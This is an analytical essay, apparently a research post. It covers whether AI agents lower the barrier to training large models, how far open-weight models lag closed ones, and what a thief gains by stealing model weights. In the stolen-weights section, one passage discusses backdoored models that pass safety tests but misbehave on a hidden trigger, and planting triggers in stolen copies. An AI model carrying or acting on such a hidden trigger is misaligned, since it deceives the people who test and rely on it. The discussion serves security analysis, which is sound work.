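The archive would help much less with other problems. Neither team could have found the torch.sum bug in an earlier log, for example, but either team's agent might have found it by reading the code. Old records can also mislead, because much of a ten-year archive would predate today's model designs and chips. The second team could use public records, such as the *K2-Horizon* logs, though these would help less with a model far larger than any open project has trained.

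The team with logs will probably waste less time overall, but it would have done so without agents too. Suppose that it wasted 10 percent of its computing before agents and the other team wasted 30 percent, and that agents cut these figures to 4 and 12 percent. The team with logs still wastes a third as much as the other, but the gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to eight. This outcome seems likely for a model whose problems are well documented in public, because the agent gives the newcomer advice that the veterans already knew. Near the frontier, where most of the relevant records are private, the archive could help more than the public advice.

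### Data that would decide between them

A direct test would need newcomers and veterans to train the same model with and without agents. Let N₀ and V₀ be the newcomers' and veterans' effort without agents, and N₁ and V₁ their effort with them. The barrier falls if

(N₀ − N₁) − (V₀ − V₁) > 0.

A test of who gains most would have to give leaders the agents they actually use, with access to their private code and logs, and newcomers the best agents they could get. Giving everyone the same agent and files would measure only the benefit of the agent itself.

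A laboratory could measure the value of its archive by replaying old incidents, which would be less expensive than four full training runs. OpenAI could run the same agent twice on the research bugs it already uses as a test, once with only the code and records of the affected experiment and once with everything the company had recorded before the incident. An increase in the success rate from 50 to 55 percent would mean that the extra records add little, while an increase to 80 percent would strongly support the concentrating argument.

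OpenAI could also learn more from its support channel by sorting posts by difficulty and by how long the person asking had worked there. If posts fell mainly among recent hires, that would suggest agents were replacing help that newcomers once got from colleagues. If hard questions had not declined, agents would have taken over only the routine ones.

Asking engineers how much agents help them would be an unreliable way to measure the benefit. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because it was small and people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to such questions. Beginners' answers might be especially unreliable, since they may not realize they missed some of their agent's mistakes.

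## What new entrants show

Several companies have recently trained their first large models. Each is a rough natural experiment, though nobody has published a matched trial comparing newcomers with veterans. If missing know-how were a major barrier, these companies would have made little progress with money and chips alone.

The table covers five of them. Start-ups tend to describe their resources more freely than large companies do, hence the dashes.

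| Company and model | People | Time to the model | Chips for pretraining | Reported cost | Borrowed software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcee, Trinity Large | About 30, plus partners | 6 months after its first small model | 2,048 | $20 million in all | TorchTitan, public Muon code, prime-rl | Base model about level with GLM-4.5's |
| Reflection, Beam | About 230 | Over 2 years from founding, 4 months from getting its main cluster | 6,144 | About $150 million a month for computing | Megatron-LM, public communication code | Tenth among open-weight models |
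| Xiaomi, MiMo-V2.6-Pro | – | About 18 months after its first small model | – | – | – | First among open-weight models when Beam came out |
| Amazon, Ergo | – | Over 3 years after its first language models | – | – | – | Best American open-weight model, December 2026 |
| Cursor, model in preparation | – | About a year of large-scale training | Part of SpaceX's Colossus | – | Open base models for its earlier systems | Unreleased when Cursor described it |

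### Arcee's first large model

Arcee is the closest of the five to a true newcomer. Data Phoenix reports that Arcee's entire business had been adapting other developers' models for corporate customers. Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, told Interconnects that 64 GPUs had been enough for that work. Arcee released its first pretrained model, with 4.5 billion weights, in July 2025. Six months later it released Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model that has 400 billion weights and uses 13 billion of them per token. The company was so little known that even Raschka (2026), a specialist who catalogs model designs, says in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that he had not been following it.

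Arcee spent $20 million on computing, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months, according to a company statement quoted by Interconnects. VentureBeat describes the 30-person team as spending that sum, nearly half of all the money it had raised, on a single 33-day run. That run used about 1.6 million chip-hours, which would cost only $8 million even at $5 per chip-hour.

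The figure of 30 people is too low, because two other companies did much of the work. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) credits 30 people at DatologyAI, which prepared all the pretraining data, and seven at Prime Intellect, which managed the clusters. The report's first two authors are Prime Intellect engineers. Arcee therefore bought or borrowed a good deal of know-how, which shows that a newcomer can now hire specialist firms for two of the hardest parts of training a model.

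Arcee also relied heavily on published work and on the reputations of the teams behind it. Atkins told Interconnects that the team spent about two months choosing an architecture from research papers. It favored methods that another laboratory had already used, that came from a reputable group, or that had convincing experiments behind them. It chose the Muon optimizer largely because Moonshot had just trained Kimi K2 with it. A more experienced team with more time would have tested Muon against the alternative first, as Nathan Lambert, who was then at Ai2, said in the same conversation that Ai2 would have done.

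Sirovatka and colleagues also drew on the fully open projects. They took ideas and documents from Olmo 3's long-text data, and followed Marin's example when they had to add a stabilizing penalty partway through training. They also checked the spread of their initial random weights against DeepSeek-V3's. Problems with this setting had caused a series of failed runs at BigScience in 2022.

The published recipes did not prevent a serious failure. In the first few attempts, the loss fell normally and the experts seemed to share the work evenly. Then the router began to favor some experts, others stopped receiving tokens, and the model stopped improving. The engineers tracked this with a simple measure,

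MaxVio = (largest load − average load) / average load,

which is 0 when all experts receive equally many tokens and 2 when the busiest receives three times its share. They lowered the learning rate and tried two changes to the layers that rescale signals. Each helped for a while, and then the imbalance returned.

Arcee suspected DeepSeek's method of balancing the experts, which nudges each expert's bias by a fixed amount after every step. Because a fixed nudge always overshoots slightly, the bias can never settle on the right value. Arcee's replacement makes the nudge proportional to tanh(2v), where v is the expert's load relative to the average, minus one. An expert with 10 percent too many tokens gets about a fifth of the largest possible correction, while one with three times the average load gets nearly all of it.

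It is unknown whether this fixed the problem. With little time left on the cluster, the team made six changes at once, including more precise arithmetic and twice as many ordinary layers before the first experts. The run then finished without a loss spike, but nobody ran the experiments that would show which changes mattered. One of the six had no effect at first because a bug had set the strength of the stabilizing penalty to zero. A better-informed team might have found the cause and changed one thing. Arcee got a working model without finding the cause, but will have to find it if it wants a much larger model.

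The resulting model was good for its size but well short of the frontier. Sirovatka and colleagues report that its base version was competitive with GLM-4.5's base model, a Chinese model from July 2025 that uses about two and a half times as many weights per token. The reasoning version, released a few months later, came close to Claude Opus 4.6 on some agent tests. It scored 76.3 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 89.2 percent for Opus, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. DeepSeek-R1 had scored 71.5 percent on the same questions more than a year earlier.

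### Larger budgets

Reflection had far more money and a less typical team. Its founders, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, came from Google DeepMind, where Antonoglou had worked on AlphaGo. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, says Reflection had raised about $4.6 billion and had grown from roughly 60 people to 230 in less than a year. Reflection rented SpaceX's cluster for $150 million a month, so its rent from July until Beam's release in mid-October would have come to about half a billion dollars, 25 times Arcee's whole budget. However, Reflection did not use the cluster only for Beam.

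Beam came out sooner than an informed outsider expected. In August, FutureSearch forecast a median release date of late January 2027, partly because the cluster had only come online in June and fitting pretraining and post-training into a quarter seemed impossible. Reflection took about four months. But Beam scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used average of test results, compared with 46 for the leading open-weight model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* calls Beam competitive with larger models such as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June.

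A rough comparison suggests that Arcee ran its chips only somewhat less efficiently than Reflection. Measured by active weights multiplied by tokens, pretraining Reflection's Beam took about two and a half times as much computing as pretraining Arcee's Trinity Large. Arcee's cluster did about three-quarters as much of this work per chip per day as Reflection's, which used chips of the same generation. The models differ too much for a precise comparison, and Reflection's cluster failed more often because it was three times as large. Still, Arcee's first-time team, using mostly borrowed software, did not waste several times as much computing as Reflection's team, which had built its own tools.

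The top open-weight model at the time was MiMo-V2.6-Pro from Xiaomi, a company best known for phones. Xiaomi had released its first MiMo model, with 7 billion weights, in April 2025. Xiaomi's rise to first place about 18 months later is the best evidence in the table that a newcomer can overtake established developers of open-weight models. The lead is not very secure, since FutureSearch notes that first place changes every month or two.

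Amazon had been releasing its own language models since 2023, so it is hardly a newcomer. Its model Ergo, released with open weights on December 1, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion per token. At release it was the best American open-weight model but trailed the best Chinese one, so Amazon, despite its wealth and years of practice, did no better than Xiaomi or Moonshot.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, first trained open base models further to write code, then decided to pretrain its own so that it could control the whole process. More companies may do the same. ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* (2026), which summarizes a talk by one of Cursor's engineers, describes agents that start training runs on request and page a researcher if the infrastructure fails. This kind of help should matter most to a young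 team, but the talk gave little detail on how Cursor handles failures, and the first model pretrained this way was not yet out. The same page describes Poolside, another coding company, whose fewer than 70 researchers run 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month and can take a new model from the start of training to release in five to eight weeks. Poolside seems to have automated much of its routine work.

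### Llama 4

Meta in 2025 is the clearest case of a developer with ample resources producing a disappointing model. It had trained Llama 3 successfully and had more accelerators than almost anyone. In April 2025 it released two smaller Llama 4 models, which many developers found weaker than their published scores suggested. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts later reports that Meta was considering abandoning Behemoth for a closed model.

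The most detailed explanation came from the research firm SemiAnalysis in July 2025. It blamed a form of attention that divided text into separate blocks, which made long chains of reasoning harder to learn. It also reported that Meta had made a mid-run change to how the router assigned tokens to experts, and had switched to text from its own web crawler without being able to clean it well enough. It said researchers were competing to get their ideas into the model, and nobody with enough experience was in charge of deciding which small experiments to trust at full scale. Meta has not confirmed this outside reconstruction.

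If it is broadly right, these problems all concerned judgment or organizational routine rather than a lack of chips. Meta may have lost some of that judgment and routine when people left. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that 11 of the 14 people named on the first Llama paper had gone, several of them to Mistral, though a much larger group had since trained Llama 3.

The comparison with Arcee suggests that experience doesn't guarantee success. Arcee's Trinity Large and Llama 4 Maverick, one of the two models Meta did release, both have 400 billion weights. Data Phoenix reports that Trinity Large's base model matched or slightly beat Maverick on coding, mathematics and reasoning. This doesn't make Arcee the better team, because it had nine more months of other people's published work to draw on. But it suggests that the methods Arcee copied in 2025 contributed more than Meta's extra experience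 had a year earlier.

Meta recovered fairly quickly. After hiring researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere, it released Muse Spark in April 2026. The model scores 155 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 156 for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. Meta could apparently buy the know-how it lacked, though a company with less to spend might not be able to. New leadership, new data and another year of computing may have mattered just as much as the hiring.

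### Why the entrants are not clean experiments

Almost all of these teams started with some existing know-how. Reflection's founders had worked at a leading laboratory, and Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher, joined Xiaomi's MiMo team in 2025. Even Arcee relied on DatologyAI, whose chief executive, Ari Morcos, had worked at Meta and DeepMind. The successes are therefore better evidence that know-how moves easily between companies than that teams can succeed without it.

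The strongest open-weight developers have also had years of practice. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes the strength of Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, mainly to its history. The series began in March 2021, before ChatGPT, and a model with 130 billion weights followed in 2022.

Distillation makes it even harder to tell how much a team knows. Part of Trinity Large's instruction data came from what Sirovatka and colleagues call "stronger teacher models". They drew its pretraining text from a collection that included more than eight trillion synthetic tokens, mostly web pages that another model had rewritten. Training on rewritten pages transfers less of the other model's ability than training on its solutions does, but it still depends on a model that somebody else had trained.

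Epoch AI tried to estimate how much distillation helps. In its clearest example, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent of the problems on the AIME mathematics contest after training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, compared with 79.8 percent for R1 itself. Gains on a broad range of tests are smaller and harder to measure. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the computing a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

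Many followers have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) together, so a model from either company may trail the frontier only because the company has too few chips. Epoch AI also found that the two companies used much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. Evidently they still had to search for methods that work, even with public recipes and copied outputs.

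The last problem is that failures are easy to miss. Arcee had raised just under $50 million, so it could hardly have paid for a second attempt if its experts had kept collapsing. A company in that position might go back to adapting other people's models, and outsiders would never hear of the failed run. Character.AI in 2024 and the Chinese company 01.AI in 2025 publicly stopped trying to train the largest models, and both cited the cost. But cost depends partly on how many runs a team wastes, so a shortage of know-how could look like a shortage of money. Five successes would mean a low barrier if six teams had tried and a high one if 50 had, but nobody has counted the attempts.

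Investors or cloud providers could supply the missing number. A provider knows which customers rented a thousand or more GPUs for a month and which of them later released a model. Even an anonymous count of those that did not, with their reasons for stopping, would be better evidence about the barrier than another success story.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The gap between open-weight and closed models has been measured much better than how new teams have fared. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The lag is the number of days between that day and the open-weight model's release.

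On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

These numbers depend on the day they are measured. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it has grown by a day every day since. It will drop suddenly when someone releases a better open-weight model. A fair comparison over time uses the lag at release, which Raschka gives for several models: 71 days for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026. On this evidence, the gap has shown no clear trend since 2024.

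Other measures put the gap at two to four months in 2026, but disagree on whether it is shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag fell from nearly ten months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to between two and three and a half by mid-2026. But much of that fall depends on the starting point. DeepSeek released R1 a month after V3, and by Raschka's measure R1 was just over four months behind. SemiAnalysis describes repeated cycles in which closed developers jump ahead and others catch up by reverse engineering and distillation.

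Extrapolating from one part of such a cycle is risky. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended the trend on an Artificial Analysis index and concluded that an open-weight model would match the frontier on December 3, 2026. Raschka measured a gap of three months on that date.

The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth. On Interconnects, Lambert similarly suspected that the popular index had become less representative of what the best closed models can do.

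Cybersecurity is one of the areas with a longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. Closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier. Barry used the same method as Raschka, with different tests. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had reported a slightly smaller gap. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 performed like closed models from four to seven months before, while the gap through most of 2025 had been six to ten months.

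A lag in months can also be converted into a difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by 4.4 months in the length of the software tasks they can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, closed models could complete tasks 2.8 times as long.

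All of these measures are backward-looking. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes them from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking gap is more useful to a government or a thief planning ahead, but nobody can measure it directly from past results because it depends on the follower's future chips, staff and agents.

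The short lag is most informative about the know-how of established followers. Pretraining a large model and then post-training it takes several months, as it did for Reflection. Moonshot matched Fable 5.1 only 64 days after that model's release, so it must have had most of Kimi K3.1 Pro under way before Fable 5.1 came out. Distillation could have helped with the last stages, but Moonshot can't have copied the whole model in that time, so its engineers evidently know how to train at this level themselves.

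The difference between Chinese and American open-weight models fits the same explanation. American companies can buy better chips more easily, so chips are unlikely to be why their models are three months further behind. Moonshot has trained several generations of very large open-weight models, while Reflection has released one. But the comparison is uneven, because the most experienced American teams mostly work on closed models.

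### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Every lag above starts at a closed model's public release, so it leaves out any time the developer had already been using the model. Suppose that a closed developer has a capability for u days before it releases a model, and that the follower has its own matching model for v days before publishing the weights. If the measured lag at release is G, the true gap is

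G + u − v.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's public gap is 64 days. If Anthropic used its model internally for five months before release and Moonshot used its own for one month, the true gap would be about six months. Those two delays are hypothetical, but the leader's delay is probably longer than the follower's in most cases, because a follower has good reason to release its model before it looks outdated.

A comparison of publicly released models would miss Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations that defend important software, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind about five months after the announcement. Had Anthropic kept its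 model secret, outsiders would have counted from the next public release instead of from April, and Z.ai would have seemed closer to Anthropic than it was.

Withholding a model can also lengthen the gap, because followers can't distill a model they can't query, as Epoch AI points out. They would then have to rely on their own research, and the time they took to catch up would measure their know-how better than any lag recorded so far.

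## Whether stolen weights are still not enough to train a successor

A thief doesn't have to wait for a developer to release a model. By stealing one that is still in internal use, a follower could close the whole gap at once. The case for thinking that the gap would soon open again has five premises:

1. A stolen model loses value as the frontier moves on.
2. Keeping up with the frontier requires training successors.
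3. Training successors requires know-how.
4. The weights do not contain that know-how.
5. The thief cannot get it quickly from anywhere else.

If all five are true, theft brings only a temporary gain.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would not help China much. Banerjee agrees in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights alone give an attacker little insight into how to do AI research. But Aschenbrenner made a large exception for models that could automate AI research. If China stole one, he wrote, it could use the model to do its own AI research, and any American lead would vanish even if China had been far behind.

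In AI 2027, a fictional scenario from April 2025, China steals an American model called Agent-2 and starts using it to speed up its research. Russia's spies routinely steal research secrets, but these are of little use to Russia because it has no major AI project of its own.

### How long the gain lasts

Let G be the thief's lag before the theft, and u the stolen model's lag behind the best model inside the victim's laboratory. Both are in months of progress at the victim's ordinary pace. If the victim then advances at speed v and the thief at speed w, with the ordinary pace counting as 1, the thief is as far behind as before after

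t = (G − u) / (v − w) months.

In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Suppose the lag is six months, the thief takes the victim's newest model (u = 0), and the victim keeps its ordinary pace (v = 1). A thief that can't improve the stolen model at all (w = 0) is six months behind again after six months. One that advances at 80 percent of the victim's speed (w = 0.8) keeps some of its gain for 30 months, and one that advances just as fast (w = 1) keeps it indefinitely. The premises about know-how amount to a claim that w is close to zero.

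Stealing a model that is already public gains a rival much less. If the victim has made four more months of progress by then, the theft gains the rival two months instead of six. Delaney and Acharya therefore argue that a follower could reach the frontier only by stealing internal models. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls the theft of such models the real risk to American interests.

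Open-weight models also limit what a thief gains, because stolen weights have little value once anyone can download an equally good model. Banerjee doubts that frontier weights are worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. But the thief may have used the stolen model to advance its own research before an equally good model is released, and it would keep that progress.

### Keeping up without training a successor

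A thief that stole each new model in turn could keep up without training anything, and would need only the know-how to run them. But developers are likely to tighten security after the first theft, as the victim does in AI 2027. Banerjee thinks attackers might get only one chance, but wouldn't be surprised if they got many.

The thief could also improve the stolen model without another large pretraining run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that techniques applied after pretraining, better tools, and better ways of reasoning when the model is running can all add a lot of capability at low cost. A modest successor therefore takes much less know-how than the victim's next large model. The larger model does seem to require it, though a thief with plenty of spare chips could replace some of that know-how with trial and error.

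### A stolen model as engineer, teacher and starting point

Stolen weights contain no record of how the victim's engineers trained the model. But a capable model can do some of the work that would otherwise require the thief to have that know-how.

A stolen model can work as an engineer. In AI 2027, Agent-2 designs and carries out experiments almost as well as the best humans, and decides which ones are worth running as well as a below-average scientist at its developer. Stealing such a model would give a thief a large part of the missing know-how in a form it could use immediately. Released agents are not at this level. Even the best one failed most of the large changes to AI software in the tests described earlier, and open-weight agents, which are free to download, did nearly as well. The thief therefore gains engineering help only to the extent that the stolen model is better than the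 best open-weight one.

Even very good AI engineers would speed up the work by only a limited amount. Later in AI 2027, the American company has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without them. The scenario attributes this to bottlenecks and diminishing returns from more coding. A thief would also have to run its AI engineers on chips that it could otherwise use for experiments.

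A stolen model can't explain its maker's private methods unless it learned them in training. Banerjee points out that a model trained on a company's internal documents might have absorbed trade secrets. Some companies train such models. Delaney and Acharya mention Gemini for Google, an internal coding assistant trained on proprietary data. But if a developer instead lets its agents look up internal documents as they work, stealing the model doesn't give the thief those documents.

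The thief would also have to decide how far to trust the stolen model's engineering work. Delaney and Acharya recount 2024 research showing that a model can pass every safety test and still misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Banerjee suggests that a developer could plant a harmless trigger to identify stolen copies, and a thief would have no easy way to rule out a harmful one. Checking the model's work takes experienced engineers, and a newcomer has few of them.

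A stolen model is a better teacher for distillation than one the thief can only query. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a model's owner can train a student on the teacher's internal probabilities, whereas outsiders usually see only its outputs. Developers also tend to hide a model's full reasoning from users, but someone running a stolen copy could see it.

But followers already learn a lot through ordinary queries. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, which it says greatly shortened their development times and cut costs. In one example, Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Some details are doubtful. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025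 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, months after both. If the general picture is right, stealing a public model would add only moderately to what these companies can already learn by querying it. But a stolen unreleased model would give them a teacher they couldn't otherwise query.

Distillation also needs a capable student model. When Epoch AI compared Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 28.9 percent of the AIME problems, far fewer than the 32-billion-weight version described earlier. Epoch AI also says that distillation alone probably can't produce strong reasoning across many kinds of task. To achieve that, a follower still has to run its own reinforcement learning and build the systems needed for it.

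Finally, the thief can use the stolen weights as the starting point for further training. Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) models the benefit of reusing an old model in roughly this way:

A = C + αS,

where C is the computing spent on the new run, S is the computing that the old model embodies, and α is the share of S that carries over. A is the computing that would produce an equally good model from scratch. For a developer that reuses its own models while its budget grows 4.2-fold a year, the benefit is small. Last year's run was only 24 percent as large as this year's, the one before it 6 percent, and so on, so even perfect reuse multiplies the developer's computing by only about 1.3.

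A thief with fewer chips than the victim gains much more in proportion. If the stolen model embodies 100 units of computing, 90 percent of that carries over, and the thief adds 20 units of its own, the new model is worth 110 units, more than five times what the thief could have achieved alone. But that is only 10 percent more than the stolen model, and the victim's next run would use 420 units at the same growth rate. Further training could therefore give the thief a slightly better successor, but not one that matches the victim's. Even the slight improvement is uncertain, because the new model inherits the old one's design, which may learn more slowly than a newer one. Epoch AI also notes that its calculation leaves out any help the models give with research.

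### What the thief can get elsewhere

The premise that a thief can't quickly get know-how elsewhere is much weaker than it was, because open recipes, shared software and AI coding agents now supply a good deal of that know-how for models somewhat behind the frontier.

A thief could also steal research secrets along with the weights. According to Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a serious leak of such secrets would involve kilobytes of data, while a theft of weights would involve terabytes. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company had broad access to these secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

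A few kilobytes can hold a formula or a data mixture, but hardly the judgment of the people who chose them or the routines of the team that ran the training. Written instructions may not be enough even for simpler tasks. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant recalls that it took considerable effort to get Google's open-weight model Gemma working properly, even with a paper describing the model and a faulty version of the code to start from.

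Using new knowledge also takes time. Epoch AI points out that a company that instantly understood a rival's methods would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival moved further ahead. Working out the methods from limited public information takes longer. A small academic team needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

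### Chips as the tighter limit

Even if know-how were easy to get, stealing weights might bring only a temporary gain, because the thief might not have enough chips to train a successor. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the US Senate, said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in restricting their supply of chips, but Epoch AI, a research group, also considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier.

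The two shortages, of current methods and of computing, can be roughly compared. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief with year-old methods needs about 2.8 times as much computing as the victim for the same result. A thief with a tenth of the victim's computing is at a larger disadvantage, equivalent to using methods 27 months out of date.

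Situational Awareness forecast in 2024 that American laboratories would pull years ahead once they stopped publishing, and that their methods would be worth a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing. Open-weight models have a measured lag of only a few months, which suggests that the lead in methods has not become that large. However, distillation and unreleased models may hide part of the lead.

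### Three thieves

A state that already has strong laboratories could use a stolen model at once. Its engineers have trained large models before and would mainly lack the victim's latest methods. Chips would be the main constraint, because they limit both the size of the successor and the number of copies of the stolen model that can work on it. The government could ease the shortage by pooling its companies' chips. In the scenario AI 2027, China gathers about 10 percent of the world's AI computing in one place before it steals Agent-2, which gives it about as much as a single top American laboratory. Such states are also among the most likely to succeed in stealing a model, and their gaps in know-how would do little to stop them from training a successor.

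A rich newcomer, such as a wealthy state that has bought a large cluster but has no experienced laboratory, is limited mainly by its lack of know-how. The original argument fits this kind of thief best. This thief also gains the most from using the stolen model as an engineer, but is the least able to check the model's work. The start-ups described earlier could openly hire veterans and specialist firms, which a thief would find harder. A thief without its own cluster could run short of computing power before its lack of know-how mattered.

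A small group with few chips can't train a successor, however much it knows. Repeating Reflection's pretraining of Beam on one server with eight of the same chips would take more than 40 years. But such a server could run a stolen model the size of the largest K2 model, which may be all a criminal group wants. The group might also sell what it stole. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief without the resources to use a research secret could pass it to someone who has them, and the same is true of weights.

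### The same theft in 2022, 2024 and 2026

If a rich newcomer with enough chips stole a leading American laboratory's best unreleased model, what the newcomer could do next would depend heavily on how well the model could do engineering work. Delaney and Acharya cite METR's finding that GPT-5, from August 2025, had about a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and that the length of task models could complete at that rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. Extending the trend in both directions gives about five minutes for December 2022, an hour for December 2024 and ten hours for December 2026.

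All five premises held in December 2022. The thief would have taken GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training that summer and would release in March 2023. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million. The thief would have had the best language model in the world, when outsiders had little better than OPT-175B and BLOOM. It could have run GPT-4, adapted it and used its answers to train smaller models. But GPT-4 could only handle five-minute tasks, such as writing a short function, and couldn't find out why a large run had failed. The public guidance consisted mostly of logbooks and papers about weaker models. To train a successor, the thief would have had to recruit experienced people and probably spend a year or more learning from its own failed runs.

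The most valuable model to steal in December 2024 would have been OpenAI's o3, which the company announced that month and released in April 2025. A thief could have read the reasoning that OpenAI hid from users and trained other models on it. Within weeks, the thief would also have had DeepSeek's reports on V3 and R1. The best next step would have been to post-train an open-weight base model with o3 as the teacher, which might have taken a few months. Pretraining a larger model would still have been risky. Arcee had the same reports and more when it trained Trinity Large a year later, and its first attempts still failed. Since o3 could manage an hour's work, it would have helped write the code, but it would not have replaced the missing engineers.

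In December 2026 the thief could have many copies of the stolen model work on public training software, using recipes for models with more than a trillion weights. A ten-hour task can include building a feature, testing it and tracing a fairly difficult bug. The thief could continue reinforcement learning from the stolen weights and might have a somewhat better model within several months. Matching the victim's next model would be much harder, because the victim has the same AI engineers as well as private methods, records of earlier runs and people who can tell when an agent is wrong.

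The stolen model would therefore be more useful in 2026 than in 2022, but the advantage might not last any longer. Suppose the newcomer was 18 months behind on both dates. In 2022, a newcomer that stole GPT-4 but could not improve it would have lost its advantage in 18 months. If the victim now moves twice as fast, as METR estimates Anthropic does, a newcomer that still could not improve the stolen model would lose its advantage in nine months. To make the advantage last 18 months, the newcomer would have to advance as fast as the victim did before it had AI agents.
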